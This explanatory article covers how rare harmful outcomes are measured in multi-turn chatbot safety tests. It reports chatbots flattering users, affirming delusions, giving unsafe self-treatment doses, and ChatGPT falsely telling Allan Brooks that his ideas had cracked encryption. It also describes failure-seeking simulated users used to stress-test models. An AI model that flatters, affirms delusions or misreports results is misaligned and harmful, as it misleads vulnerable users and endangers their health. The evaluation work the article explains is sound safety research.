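# Measuring rare bad outcomes in multi-turn safety evaluations of chatbots

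## Long conversations and the few that go wrong

A multi-turn safety evaluation is a test in which a chatbot holds a whole conversation instead of answering one question, and a grader checks what it wrote for harm. AI developers and outside researchers run such tests because some harms take many messages to appear. A chatbot may respond sensibly to a strange idea when it first comes up and, two hundred messages later, help the person act on it. Such conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare that a test of ordinary size may contain none.

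The target model is the chatbot being tested. A turn is one user message and the reply to it, and a trajectory is the whole conversation, a sequence of turns in which each depends on the earlier ones. Evaluators cannot ethically put people in crisis through test conversations, so they often have a second language model write the user's side. This simulated user follows a user profile, a written description of a person's circumstances, vulnerability and aims. Other evaluators start from real transcripts of people who came to harm. A judge, either another model or a person, scores the replies or the whole conversation for harm. A reply or conversation counts as a failure if its score reaches a threshold the evaluators set beforehand.

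In an invented example, the profile describes a man who has slept badly for a week and suspects that passing cars are signalling to him. The simulated user first asks why headlights sometimes seem to flash twice, and the target model explains that cars bounce on uneven roads. The simulated user then writes that one car flashed just as he thought of his dead brother, and the target model replies that the timing is remarkable. In the third turn, he asks for help keeping a log of the messages, and the target model draws up a table with a column for what each flash meant. On a harm scale from 0 to 4 with the threshold at 3, a judge might score these replies 0, 1 and 3, so the conversation would fail at its third turn. In another run with the same profile, the second reply might happen to mention that tired people notice coincidences, and the simulated user might then never ask for a log.

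### A conversation as a random process

The two runs differ because the target model's replies are random. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and draws from them, so the same history can produce different replies. The user's messages vary too, and they depend on who the user is as well as on what has passed so far. Write z for the user, h for the history, u for a message and r for a reply. The probability of a particular conversation of T turns is then a product over the turns t = 1 to T:

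P(conversation | z) = ∏ P(uₜ | z, hₜ₋₁) × P(rₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

The first factor describes the user, and the second describes the target model. Both depend on the conversation history, which is how an early accident affects later turns.

Conversations therefore vary with the user, with chance in each reply, and with length. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reported on a study at one large medical center, where 61% of the cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This suggests that the danger falls unevenly across users, though the figure doesn't measure the risk for such patients.

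Longer conversations are riskier partly because they give a chatbot more chances to fail. At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per turn, about 0.1% of ten-turn conversations would contain a failure, compared with about 9.5% of thousand-turn conversations. The risk per turn may also rise as the conversation grows. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 40-turn OpenAI evaluation on suicide and self-harm in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages rose. The October version was steadier, so the decline depends on the model and developers can reduce it.

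*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how much one chance event early in a very simple conversation can affect the rest of it. The simulated user is unsure about a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot picks its evidence impartially, but with probability π the reply is sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot picks or invents evidence to support the opinion she has just voiced.

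In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds on one side by 1.5. The user's first opinion is equally likely to be true or false. In the extreme case, π = 1, if she voices the false opinion, the reply raises her belief in it to 60%, which makes her 60% likely to voice it again. A second such round raises her belief to 69% and a third to 77%. Once she has received twelve more replies for the falsehood than against it, her belief is above 99%, the level that Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic delusional spiral. Half of the simulated conversations at π = 1 reach that level. With an impartial chatbot, the evidence favours the truth three times in five, and the chance of ever reaching that level is under 1%.

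Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, ignoring what the user had said. It produced some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero. False information alone can therefore cause spirals, and the feedback between message and reply makes them more common. The researchers chose their parameters for plausibility, and a simulated user with one belief and perfect logic is very different from a real person, so none of these rates is an estimate for real chatbots. The mechanism by which users with identical starting points become certain of opposite things does carry over.

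### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days. He came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. New York Times reporters used his chat history to reconstruct what happened in *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, an article syndicated in DT Next.

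Brooks's conversation began with a request to explain pi in simple terms. When it moved on to physics, he remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where fairly straightforward replies became flattering. Eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". Later it falsely reported that a simulation based on his ideas had cracked industry-standard encryption. Brooks wrote to security professionals and the US National Security Agency to warn them. When almost nobody answered, ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of his findings, treating evidence against the idea as support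 for it. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

Few of these steps look alarming on their own. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who read parts of the exchange for the reporters, said "it's never that disturbing, the transcript itself", though he thought the psychological harm was clear.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the full transcripts, more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that he later ran automatic safety classifiers, which OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab, on the conversation, and that they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. According to a TechCrunch article, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages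 showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed Brooks's uniqueness. Bad replies were the norm in this conversation. Replies that share a history tend to go wrong together, and the rare event an evaluator has to catch is a conversation of this kind.

Brooks got out after describing his discoveries to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which had none of the conversation's history and put the chance of their being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". The reporters then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the ChatGPT exchange, fewer than 20 messages at a time, and asked each for the next reply. Both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they joined. The comparison is loose because Brooks's summary differed from the excerpts in wording as well as length, and a handful of excerpts is too few to estimate a rate. Still,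 it suggests that the accumulated history was a large part of the problem, more than any defect specific to ChatGPT. Opening a new chat does not always remove that history. Toner noted that ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI released in February 2025, pulls context from earlier chats into new ones.

### How often it happens

The public learns of cases like this one when somebody comes forward. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 that the Human Line Project, a group that documents them, had collected. Such a count has no denominator. For rates one has to go to the companies that hold the traffic, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October of that year, contains these estimates:

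| Signs in the user | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Pulitzer Center reported 800 million weekly users, which puts the first row at 560,000 people a week and the second at 1.2 million. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement change the result a lot when events are this rare, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough of the real cases.

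These figures are shares of users who show signs of distress, not of users whom ChatGPT harmed. Some of those people were already in crisis and got a good answer. Estimating failures also requires the probability that such a user gets a bad reply. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI published only a relative change, an estimated 65% fall in undesired responses to challenging mental-health conversations, without the starting rate. It did publish an absolute score of 92% compliance with its desired behaviour on more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so multiplying 0.07% by the remaining 8% would not give the failure rate for any actual population.

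Even with a full transcript, people can disagree about the user's condition. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. Some of the harm also occurs outside the dangerous part of the conversation. In an interview carried by WAER (2026), Brooks described having suicidal thoughts once he learned that none of it was real.

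Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who’s in Charge?*, come closer to a measure of what the chatbot did. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations and a larger one graded the rest, with separate grades for the state of the user and for the conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs:

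- About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user.
- In 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300, the potential for distorting the user's view of reality was severe. That grade covers replies that confirm delusional beliefs and replies that supply fabricated information.
- In 0.048% there were signs that the distortion had actually taken hold, for instance that the user had acted on a false belief.

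The last figure also covers conversations with moderate potential, so it is not a subset of the one above it. The authors regard it as a probable lower bound, since people who act on bad guidance may never come back to mention it. The screening step also missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but that standard counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, and a modest number of such errors would change a rate as small as 0.076%. The authors could examine only single conversations, so they could not have followed a spiral across separate chats.

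### The arithmetic of scale

The expected number of failures is the failure probability multiplied by the number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues take 100 million conversations a day as a conservative figure for a large chatbot. At that volume, a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 means about 1,000 failures a day. Their own rate of 0.076% for conversations with severe potential for distorting reality would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, making a similar point about users: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". But an evaluator who runs 1,000 test conversations at a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 99% chance of seeing no failures.

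The multiplication works only if the probability and the number of conversations refer to the same population. Evaluators call this population the reference distribution, meaning the stated mix of users or conversations for which a measured probability holds. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a highly vulnerable user, that the target model fails in 1 in 100 of those, and that it never fails with anyone else. The overall failure probability is then 1 in 100,000. A test that uses only vulnerable profiles will correctly measure a failure rate of 1%, and a test that leaves them out will correctly measure zero.

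Real traffic is similarly uneven. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. In software development, which made up around 40% of all use, the share was below 1%. If many programmers moved to another product, the overall rate on Claude.ai would rise even though the chatbot had not changed.

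## What averages and single-turn scores hide

Evaluators usually want one number for a whole set of conversations, but the obvious choice, the mean score, can mislead them. In an invented example, Systems A and B each hold 1,000 ten-turn conversations, and a judge scores every reply from 1 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful), with the failure threshold at 7. All of System A's replies score 2.0. System B's replies score 1.9, except that the last five replies in 20 conversations score 9.0. System B has the lower mean, about 1.97, even though 2% of its conversations contain replies above the failure threshold and none of System A's do.

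| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, all replies | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Mean score, first replies only | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Replies that fail | 0% | 1% |
| Conversations with at least one failing reply | 0% | 2% |

Twenty of System B's users received five dangerous replies in a row, while none of System A's users received a dangerous reply. System B still has the better mean, and because its first replies are also better, it would do better on a test made of single questions too.

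B has the better mean because small improvements can offset large harms. The ten scores in an ordinary conversation with B add up to one point less than those in a conversation with A, while the scores in a bad one add up to 34.5 points more. In a ranking by the mean, 35 slightly milder conversations therefore make up for one dangerous one. B could have had 28 bad conversations and still had the better mean. Averaging within each conversation before applying the threshold would be even worse. A bad conversation averages 5.45, which is below the threshold of 7, so B would appear to have no failures.

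Counting failing replies is better than averaging scores, but it doesn't show how the failures are grouped into conversations. B's 100 failing replies could have come from 10 conversations that failed at every turn, or from 100 that failed once each. With 1% of replies failing, the any-turn failure rate, meaning the share of conversations with at least one failing reply, could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Randomly shuffling all the replies among the conversations would leave the mean and the share of failing replies unchanged but raise the any-turn rate from 2% to about 9.6%.

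*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) argues that turn averages don't show whether a model is reliable within one patient's consultation. To address this, its medical benchmark, built from real patients' questions, includes a consistency score, which is 1 if a model's scores never vary within a conversation and 0 if they span the whole scale in every conversation. But this score is also averaged over conversations, and System B would get about 0.98.

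In real use, too, most conversations can score well while a minority score badly. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge model scored the replies from 1 (most dangerous) to 7, and each conversation took the score of its worst reply. The median was 6 in all four countries, and the most common score was 7. Yet between 20.6% of conversations (Nigeria) and 26.3% (Pakistan) scored 3 or less, which the researchers class as high-risk, and more than half of the users in every country had received at least one high-risk reply.

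Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then gave the judge a profile of each user, drawn from that person's earlier conversations, and the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for instance, carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious risk for someone with an ulcer. These rates measure how often a model graded advice as risky. They are weak evidence of how many people came to harm, because the participants were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing platform and a score of 3 means only "somewhat unsafe".

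### After a safe first reply

Single-turn tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and they have been the usual approach. According to *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), earlier work on chatbots and mental health mostly examined general therapeutic quality or single-turn crisis detection. Such tests help predict how a model will behave in a longer conversation only if a model that answers the first message safely tends to keep answering safely.

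Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested this with 500 scenarios about self-treatment. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, asks for medication advice and announces a plan to treat it without a doctor. Two follow-ups pursue the same aim in other words, such as by asking what doctors normally prescribe, what another patient would take, or what dose is usual. The researchers fixed all three messages in advance and ran every scenario on eight models, keeping each model's earlier replies in the history, for a total of 4,000 conversations. A reply counted as unsafe if it moved the plan forward, for example by confirming a drug or giving a dose, even if it also told the user to see a doctor.

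At the first turn 26.4% of replies were unsafe. At the second turn the figure was 63.0%, and at the third 53.1%. Altogether 71.6% of conversations contained an unsafe reply, and of the 2,915 that began with a safe one, 61.4% later failed. The models differed enormously (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Unsafe first reply | Unsafe replies, mean of three turns | Conversations with any unsafe reply | Later failure after a safe first reply |
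|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8 | 17.5 | 35.6 | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 49.0 | 38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 | 35.5 | 58.8 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4 | 47.4 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8 | 55.2 | 80.8 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8 | 56.4 | 86.6 | 81.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0 | 73.9 | 90.6 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 67.8 | 97.2 | 96.2 |

Grading only the last reply would have missed 742 conversations that contained an unsafe reply but did not end on one. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn, 495 were safe again at the third, but the user already had the information by then.

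Most first failures came early. Among conversations with no previous unsafe reply, 54% had one at the second turn but only 17% at the third. The overall failure rate at the third turn was higher, at 53.1%, because most of the conversations it counts had already failed. Unsafe replies were also concentrated in some conversations. If Claude Sonnet 4.6's unsafe replies had been spread randomly across its conversations, 61% of them would have contained at least one, but only 49% did. Some scenarios were probably harder than others, so the shared conversation history may not explain all of this clustering.

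Part of the jump between the first two turns comes from the questions themselves. After a safe first reply, asking what other people take drew an unsafe answer 79.9% of the time, while asking how to get the drug from a pharmacy did so only 21.5% of the time. Jamil and Schmitt didn't test the follow-up questions without the first message, so their results can't separate the effect of the history from that of the wording. The history can also make an otherwise harmless answer unsafe. Telling someone what doctors prescribe for an abscess is sharing textbook knowledge if they ask only that, but it becomes a treatment plan if they have already promised to take whatever the chatbot names. A single-turn test of the second question would miss this failure.

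Two physicians checked 400 of the conversations and found somewhat more failures than the automatic judge had (70.5% against 66.0%), so the headline rate is probably a little low for these scenarios. Every scenario involves a serious illness and a declared plan to self-treat, so the rate is not an estimate for ordinary medical questions. The researchers ran each scenario once per model, at the setting that makes replies least random wherever the provider allowed it, so a failure that occurs in one run out of a thousand would almost never appear.

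### Fifty replies later

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a simulated user press the same harmful request for much longer than three turns. They tested three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the model under test played the user, with instructions to persist, and a safety classifier called Llama Guard labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

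For short conversations they explored every branch of a tree. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two answers to each, and so on through 11 messages, which gives 2,048 paths per tree. For long conversations a full tree would be impossibly large, so they sampled 2,500 separate conversations per model and request and followed each through 101 messages, 51 of them replies. The share of safe replies fell as follows, with each range covering the six combinations of model and request:

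- first reply: 85% to 100%
- sixth reply: 38% to 61%
- fifty-first reply: 15% to 44%

The lowest figure, 15%, is the share of Gemma-4-26B's replies that were safe at one point in the conversation on the medical request. The share of conversations that stayed safe throughout cannot be higher, so at least 85% of them contained an unsafe reply, even though 85% of the first replies were safe.

The classifier also labelled the simulated user's messages, and it rated more of them safe as the conversation went on, while the model's replies got worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the model was reacting to the accumulated history and not only to the latest message. They add that a message can look innocent to a classifier and still serve the harmful aim. They tested two requests, using one automatic judge and the same model as both user and chatbot, so they present the work as a proof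 of concept and don't claim to know how common the decline is.

*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) describes a small November experiment closer to the case of Allan Brooks. Simulated users put delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model over many turns. The models affirmed claims that they had criticised correctly when Luthra presented them on their own. These models would therefore have passed a test of whether they could recognise a delusion, even though they encouraged one in a longer conversation.

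Luthra also tried to correct the models mid-conversation, for instance by telling them at the fourth turn to be honest. The models pushed back, but drifted into agreement again within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the subject. Luthra favors the explanation that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs one brief correction, but the experiment didn't test this. Most of the interventions ran on a single model, with small samples. Taking a claim out of its conversation also removes the user, the slow build-up and the model's earlier replies all at once, so comparing the two can't show which of them matters.

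Chatbots do not always become less safe in long conversations. 404 Media reported on tests with users who showed signs of delusion, in which the models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the chats went on. Scoring only those models' first replies would make the rest of the conversation look worse than it was.

Failures are common in the self-treatment scenarios and under persistent pressure. Both studies show that a model's first reply is a poor guide to its fortieth, or even its second. But they put the models under pressure that most users never apply, so they don't show how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports on a study that found lower rates. A user repeatedly made the same false statement to seven models, which affirmed it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their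 replies, depending on the model. Some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

### Whether the ranking survives

A developer choosing between two models may not need exact failure rates if a single-turn test ranks the models correctly. In the self-treatment study, ranking models by unsafe first replies and by later failure after a safe start gave the same order for 24 of the 28 possible pairs and the opposite order for the other four. In one of those four, GPT-5.4 Mini was unsafe at the first turn more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (33.8% against 25.8%), but failed less often after a safe start (70.9% against 96.2%).

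The rate of later failure can also mislead, because each model is judged only on the conversations where its first reply was safe, and these differ between models. Llama 4 Maverick answered safely at the first turn in only 219 of its 500 scenarios, presumably the easier ones for it. Its rate of later failure was slightly lower than DeepSeek v4 Pro's, although more of its conversations contained an unsafe reply overall.

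*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 13 open-weight models ranked on 715 single-turn items and on 100 scripted four-turn conversations, all written to resemble situations in Chinese teenagers' lives. A judge model scored the responses from −2 (clearly helps the dangerous plan) to +2 (safe and useful). The models' mean scores on the two parts had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. InternLM2.5-20B fell from first place on single turns to third on conversations, GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite dropped from third to eighth.

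Some of the gap between 0.73 and 1 would appear even if conversation had no effect, because the two parts contain different items and 100 conversations are too few to rank 13 models precisely. Two separate sets of single questions would not correlate perfectly either, so 0.73 should be compared with the correlation between two such sets rather than with 1. The same problem arises when comparing average scores instead of ranks. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of crisis support, reports averages of 0.685 on multi-turn tasks and 0.742 on single-turn tasks. It does not attribute the difference to conversation length, since the longer tasks may simply be harder or have stricter grading criteria. It also withdrew an attempt to measure decline turn by turn, because clinicians' labels for individual turns agreed barely more than they would by chance.

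The scores within each part of the adolescent benchmark are stronger evidence against relying on an average. On items about law and public order, the models averaged +1.0, yet 19% of their replies scored negative, meaning they at least partly helped with the risky plan. On fifteen items about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults offline, every model scored negative at least nine times, and InternLM2.5-20B, the leader on single turns, did so twelve times. GLM-4-32B, the leader on conversations, scored negative in six of the ten where the user built up a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. The judge was harsher than the one human annotator in 38 of their 40 disagreements, so the true rates of negative scores may be lower, but no one could have identified these situations from the leaders' overall scores.

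### When a mean is enough

A failure rate is a mean in which each failing conversation counts as 1 and every other conversation as 0. If a harm score measured actual damage in units that could be added up, its mean times the number of conversations would be the total damage, and the mean would be the right basis for many decisions. But nobody believes the 1-to-10 scale works this way, with a reply scoring 9 doing only four and a half times the damage of one scoring 2.

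On such a scale the mean alone rules out very little. Since no score is below 1, a mean of m guarantees only that

share of replies scoring 7 or more ≤ (m − 1) / (7 − 1)

which is a case of Markov's inequality. For System B, with a mean of 1.97, the limit is about 16%, and the true share is 1%. If the evaluator also knows the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their mean, Cantelli's inequality gives a tighter limit:

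share of replies scoring 7 or more ≤ σ² / (σ² + (7 − m)²)

System B's standard deviation is 0.71, which brings the limit down to 1.9%.

A mean suffices when scores vary little. By the formula, guaranteeing fewer than one failing reply in 100,000 at a mean of 2 would require a standard deviation below 0.016. System A qualifies because all its replies score the same, but no real chatbot is that uniform. The evaluator also has to estimate the standard deviation from the test. If the test happened to include none of B's 20 bad conversations, the scores would show no variation, and the mean would look safe to use.

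Averaging within a conversation hides less than averaging across conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that average turn scores closely tracked scores for the full conversation. In the invented example, the bad conversations average 5.45 and the others 1.9, so the bad ones stand out if the evaluator looks at conversations one by one. Pooling all 1,000 hides them. Tail statistics such as quantiles and conditional value at risk (the average over the worst few per cent) therefore start from separate conversation scores.

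A mean can also be enough for choosing between systems, if it ranks them in the same order as their worst outcomes do. In the self-treatment study, the average share of unsafe replies over three turns ranks the eight models in the same order as the any-turn rate, except for one pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe replies than Llama 4 Maverick (67.8% against 73.9%), but more of its conversations contained at least one (97.2% against 90.6%). Any column of the table would be enough to choose between Grok 4.3 and either of these models. But estimating how many of Grok's conversations would contain unsafe advice requires the any-turn rate of 35.6%, which is about twice its average of 17.5%.

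## Building simulated users

The failure rates in the self-treatment study apply to three specific messages, which every model received in the same order. A different user would have asked other questions and got other answers. To measure how often conversations go wrong, evaluators must first decide who is talking to the target model and how that person reacts to its replies. Aquilina and colleagues describe simulated personas as standard practice in recent mental health safety tests.

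### The loop

Take again the man who thinks that passing cars are signalling to him. An evaluator would produce his conversation as follows:

1. The evaluator writes the user profile. Besides the man's circumstances, it contains his aim, which is to find somebody who agrees with him. Only the simulated user gets this text.
2. The simulated user writes a message. Developers train chat models to answer as an assistant, so the software swaps the roles, presenting the target model's replies as incoming messages for the simulated user to answer in the man's voice.
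3. The software sends the message to the target model, together with the conversation so far, and records the reply.
4. The software adds the message and the reply to the history. If the reply pointed out that tired people notice coincidences, the next message can take that into account.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a stopping rule ends the conversation, either after a fixed number of turns or when the simulated user decides that it has got what it was after.
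6. A judge scores the replies, the whole conversation, or both.

The evaluator then runs the same profile several more times.

In the formula for the probability of a conversation, the loop leaves the target model's factor alone and changes the user's. Write q for the probability that the simulated user sends a given message:

P(simulated conversation | z) = ∏ q(uₜ | z, hₜ₋₁) × P(rₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

The target model writes the replies, but the simulated user, q, writes the messages that prompt them, so the measured failure rate is a rate under q. Much of the difference between tests comes from how evaluators choose q.

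### Scripts, role-play and deliberate searching

The simplest simulated user is a fixed script, which sends the same messages whatever the target model replies. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used a script of 30 messages, one per day, from a stressed, isolated and sleepless man who moves from mild odd experiences to psychotic ideas. The study sent the messages in sequence to fifteen models and collected 449 replies instead of 450, because Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation when it received the last message.

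A script makes models easy to compare, since they all face the same user. But the user's messages don't change in response to the model's replies. Even if a reply on day 5 would have persuaded a real person to get some sleep and see a doctor, the day 6 message would be the same. A script therefore can't show whether a good reply would have ended the spiral or whether a bad one would have sped it up.

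In cooperative role-play, the simulated user follows the profile and reacts to each reply as that person might, with no instruction to cause trouble. If the imitation were faithful (a question discussed in the next section), the failure rate would estimate how often such a person gets a harmful reply. Evaluators often steer the role-play to make sure the dangerous subject comes up. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a persona chats with an assistant and then, following a script, announces a crisis such as suicidal thoughts in its own style. The user later returns to the subject at set points. On one path, which has a probability of 0.50, the user reflects on what triggered the crisis and commits to a next step such as seeing a therapist. The paper warns that these probabilities are design choices and do not estimate how often people in crisis follow each path. Any failure rate averaged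 over the paths also depends on these choices.

A failure-seeking simulator also has a profile, but its instructions tell it to draw a harmful reply from the target model. Suppose it succeeds in 60% of conversations. If 1 in 10,000 real conversations unfolds like the simulator's, those conversations contribute 6 failures per 100,000. If only 1 in 10 million does, they contribute 6 per 100 million. The test result is 60% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how often people reach a failure. It shows that a failure is reachable, which a single transcript would also show. A search that finds no failure doesn't rule one out, because a more skilful simulator, or the same one with more turns, might have found one. Searching is still a reasonable way to compare models, since a model that takes longer to fail against the same simulator is harder to steer into failure in that way.

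People can also play the user. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the prompts for *DistressBench*, and trained testers who specialise in provoking failures produced its long conversations. The contributors used no real crisis transcripts and were told not to reproduce identifiable details from real cases. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test of six models for which the company Mpathic also relied on clinicians. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but did worse when the signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

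A clinician may know how patients hint at things they don't want to say. But human testing is slow and hard to standardise, and it yields too few conversations to estimate a rare failure rate. Testers may also all settle on the same few tricks. If clinicians are asked to find failures, the result depends on how hard they push, as it does with a failure-seeking model.

### SIM-VAIL

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, built a large failure-seeking test called SIM-VAIL and published it in Nature Medicine. Their simulated users each have one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each user also has one of six intents:

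- to have a belief confirmed
- to get reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- to depend on the chatbot emotionally
- to play down symptoms
- to get permission for a risky action, or help with it
- to have suffering or an extreme mental state glorified

The researchers ran all 30 combinations three times against each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810 conversations (5 × 6 × 9 × 3). The median conversation lasted eight turns, and none lasted more than ten.

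The conversations ran in Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, plays a user and probes another model. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three psychiatrists wrote the profiles of the users it played. In one, it plays a depressed user who presents serious distress as "just stress" and keeps inviting the chatbot to agree that nothing is wrong. General instructions told the auditor to stay in character while planning messages likely to elicit a safety failure, and to stop once it judged that it had succeeded. The profiles forbade direct requests for instructions on self-harm, violence or crime, so that any harm would come from the chatbot's own behaviour and not from a plainly unacceptable request.

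Petri can also rewind a conversation so that the auditor can try a different message, and it can write the beginning of the target's reply. Both functions help an auditor search for failures, but an evaluator who wanted a failure rate would have to switch them off or correct for them, because users never see the attempts an auditor has discarded.

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions relevant to mental health, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each turn separately. Scores for "concerning behavior", the overall measure, were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for users with OCD. Among the intents, glorification, emotional dependence and risky actions led to the most concerning behaviour, and reassurance led to the least. The combination of condition and intent also mattered, as users with OCD generally got safe replies except when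 they sought dependence or help with risky plans.

The harm tended to be open, including harm to others, with mania and psychosis, while the other three vulnerabilities tended to involve dependence and avoidance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

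These failures were also easy to reach. For a later experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for conversations in which a reply scored at least 7 and at least one more turn followed. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only two such conversations, and found 518 among the 720 conversations with the other eight models. At a threshold of 7, the any-turn failure rate for those models was therefore at least 72%. In the Claude.ai traffic described earlier, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential for distorting reality. The two studies used different models and scales, but a very large gap is to be expected because all of SIM-VAIL's users in this count were vulnerable and trying to elicit bad replies.

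Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score may be biased, because the same model also played the user and scored the individual turns. When the researchers retested it with GPT-5 as both auditor and judge, its average rose from 1.02 to 1.9. They consider bias ruled out because 1.9 is still below GPT-5's 3.02. But the 3.02 comes from the original auditor and judge, and they did not report retesting the other models with GPT-5 in those roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably still the safest of the nine models, but how close its score is to perfect depends on which models act as auditor and judge.

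### How the conversations got worse

Scores rose over the course of the conversations, most steeply with mania and psychosis. The researchers sorted all 810 by the shape of their turn-by-turn scores and got four types:

- *low risk*, with almost no increase
- *gradual escalation*, with concerning behaviour building up over the turns
- *early escalation*, where it appeared soon after the first turn and stayed
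- *recovery*, where it rose and then declined

These types overlap. A standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, on which 1 is perfect, was highest for four groups but reached only 0.32. Some of the rise comes from the study's design, since the auditor kept pushing and could stop after a success. But when the researchers continued the shortened conversations to ten turns, the average conversation score rose by only 0.23 points.

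Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the pattern to a loop in which the chatbot's supportive replies strengthen the thought patterns that make the user vulnerable, and the user's next messages prompt more such replies. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that the first version of the paper had not established this. One reviewer pointed out that the scores would also rise if the chatbot simply got worse with any user in crisis, whatever the user wrote. The reviewer suggested changing a message partway through to see whether the conversation changed course, and the researchers added two such experiments.

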